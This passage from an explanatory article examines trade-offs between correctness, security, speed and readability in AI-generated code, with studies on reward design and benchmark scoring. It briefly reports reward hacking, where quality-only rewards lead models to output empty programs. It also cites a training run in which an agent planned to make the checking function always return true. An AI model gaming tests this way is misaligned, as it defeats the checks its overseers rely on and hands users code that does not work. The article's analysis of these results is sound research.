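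Publication bias probably makes the published results look better than they should, and researchers also choose the benchmarks for testing their own techniques. Kadam repeated the count using only peer-reviewed studies and found almost the same share of decreases, 7.8% compared with 7.5% of all 737 results. Preprints therefore don't explain the pattern, but this check can't detect a bias that also affects peer-reviewed studies.

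Rerunning the techniques is a better test. The 66 that Kadam reran on Gemma 4 31B all came from papers that reported a gain in the target quality and no loss of correctness. Yet 15 failed to improve every measure of their target, even compared with a single call. Some may work better on the models they were designed for, but the result suggests the published gains are somewhat optimistic. Most of the 66 lost correctness on the old benchmarks, as in the table for Gemma. On the new contests, 57 scored higher than a single call, but no difference exceeded the margin.

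### Conflicts built into the task

Some trade-offs would remain even with a perfect programmer. The deliberately slow password calculation is one of them. The server runs the same calculation as a thief guessing passwords, so a faster version helps both. If each guess takes a microsecond, one processor can try ten million common passwords in ten seconds, but if each takes a tenth of a second, the same list takes more than eleven days. Even here some choices are better than others, because some methods also need a lot of memory, which makes specialised guessing hardware less useful.

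A specification can also rule out a secure solution. If a website must let visitors publish any script on pages that other people open, no program can both meet that requirement and prevent cross-site scripting, so someone has to change the specification.

A model's mistake can look like a trade-off between security and correctness. One of Al Mamun and Uddin's tasks is to write a function that lists the contents of any valid directory. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a prompt with examples that an automatic optimiser had selected. One of its five programs rejected every absolute path, such as `/tmp/reports`, and others allowed only paths inside the current folder. All five passed the security test, but only one passed the functional test.

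The permissive specification wasn't to blame, because all five programs passed both tests when the same model worked within SecGent. SecGent's version passes the path to the listing program as a separate argument, without using a command shell, so an attacker can't hide another command in it. The danger came from the shell, so restricting the paths was unnecessary.

Speed and readability can conflict too. These lines of C count the ones in a 32-bit binary number, where `v` is an unsigned integer:

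```c
v = v - ((v >> 1) & 0x55555555);
v = (v & 0x33333333) + ((v >> 2) & 0x33333333);
count = (((v + (v >> 4)) & 0x0F0F0F0F) * 0x01010101) >> 24;
```

The bit-manipulation method for counting the 1 bits in an integer takes 12 arithmetic and bit operations, while a loop that checks each bit takes several times as many but is much easier to follow. A well-named function can keep the difficult code in one place. In current versions of Python, `n.bit_count()` is both clear and fast because Python supplies the low-level code. Kadam found almost no research on whether making code faster or more secure harms its readability, so nobody knows how common such conflicts are in generated code.

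A reference solution that passes all of a task's tests can rule out a built-in conflict between them. Failing to find such a solution is much weaker evidence that a conflict exists, because the solution may just be difficult to write.

A trade-off can also come from the limits of what a model can do reliably. *ParEVO* (2026) trained models to write code that runs on many processor cores at once. On graph problems, the pass rate rose from 42% to 76%, but the speed-up fell from 21 times to 13 times. The trained model tended to use safe, ready-made operations instead of finely tuned ones that are faster but easier to get wrong. A skilled programmer can get the faster operations right, so the trade-off isn't inherent in the task, but the model's users still face it.

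### Training for both qualities

Researchers can test whether two qualities are compatible by training a model with rewards for both. If it does nearly as well on each quality as a model rewarded for that quality alone, most of the apparent conflict was avoidable.

REAL is a reinforcement learning method that Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Its quality reward is 1 if an analyser finds no fault and 0 otherwise. Its correctness reward is the share of tests the program passes. The combined reward is a weighted average of the two, with a penalty for code that won't run.

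When the reward measures only quality, an empty program scores 1, the same as a good program. This explains the empty programs and outputs containing only comments mentioned earlier. When correctness and quality have equal weight, an empty program scores 0.5, the same as a working program with a quality fault, and only a program that is both correct and clean scores 1.

The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. SafeSQL tests database queries for SQL injection. APPS+ uses MyPy, a Python type checker, to test for maintainability faults such as missing type annotations.

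| Reward | SafeSQL: working | Secure | Both | APPS+: working | Maintainable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Correctness only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training for correctness alone almost eliminated secure queries because the reward left out security. With the combined reward, every query was secure and the model solved only one fewer of the 85 SafeSQL tasks, so the trade-off between security and correctness was small. Training for quality alone did the most damage to the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. On APPS+, 99.8% of its programs passed the quality check, but only 4.4% worked, down from 19.7% before training.

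These results fail the sixth check because Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same detectors that supplied the reward. MyPy also covers only a narrow part of maintainability. Kadam's reinforcement learning offers a more independent test, since it rewarded the two Gemma models for passing tests without analyser findings. Compared with best-of-4 from the original models, the retrained models produced 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines. Cognitive complexity, the joint rates on CWEval and BaxBench, and correctness on the new contests showed no clear change. The combined reward avoided the collapse into empty code, but most of the improvement was in the analyser's own counts.

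A correctness reward is also only as good as its tests. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make the checking function always return true.

The results for speed are more encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first added running time directly to the reward on an existing set of contest problems. The share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution rose by 5% at most, and the overall pass rate hardly changed.

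Part of the difficulty was measuring running time. When the researchers reran unchanged programs on the busy training machines, the programs' speed rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They moved the timing to separate machines and wrote larger test inputs. After these changes, rewarding speed directly raised the share of correct and fast programs by 15%, but the overall pass rate fell by 2% to 4%.

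They then redesigned the reward so that fast but wrong programs gained nothing, and adapted the training algorithm to it. With CWM 32B, an open model from Meta, 50.4% of programs were then both correct and fast, compared with 30.7% after training for correctness alone. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, so making programs faster did not require the earlier loss.

Other training results are consistent with this. In *RLPF* (2026), a correctness-only reward gave a pass rate of 50%, and about 63% of the passing programs beat the speed baseline. A performance reward raised that share to roughly 85% at a similar pass rate. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for correctness first and then for speed, which improved correctness by 10.18% and speed by 7.75%. The paper found that a model that already writes correct code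 is a better starting point for speed training.

Security can improve in a similar way without retraining. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) adjusts a model's internal signals while it writes. This raised Llama 3's pass rate from 75.9% to 78.8% and its joint rate from 49.7% to 52.9%, and Mistral improved on both measures too. According to the paper, models specialised in code typically lose correctness when they become more secure, but the task vectors of Wang and colleagues raised the average joint rate of six such models with little change in their average pass rate.

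### One frontier, scored two ways

A chart of correctness against speed shows how much the scoring method matters. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards, including ones for passing tests and for speed. Their method stops rewards with a large numerical range from dominating the model's training updates. They tested the models on 228 LeetCode problems and plotted the frontier. All three results on it came from their own method. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

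| Model size | Programs that passed | Passing programs faster than the reference | All programs that passed and were faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9 (3.9%) | 67.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 billion | 33 (14.5%) | 60.0% | 8.7% |
| 7 billion | 55 (24.1%) | 51.4% | 12.4% |

Correctness rises and efficiency falls from top to bottom, but the efficiency score covers only passing programs. The smallest model's 67.9% is therefore based on nine programs, probably for the easiest problems. When failures count as zero, the largest model leads on both correctness and speed, so these results show no trade-off between the two.

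The same problem affects comparisons before and after training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the number of passing programs rose from 7 to 20, while the efficiency score fell from 58.9% to 46.7%. But the number of programs that were both correct and faster than the reference rose from about four to about nine.
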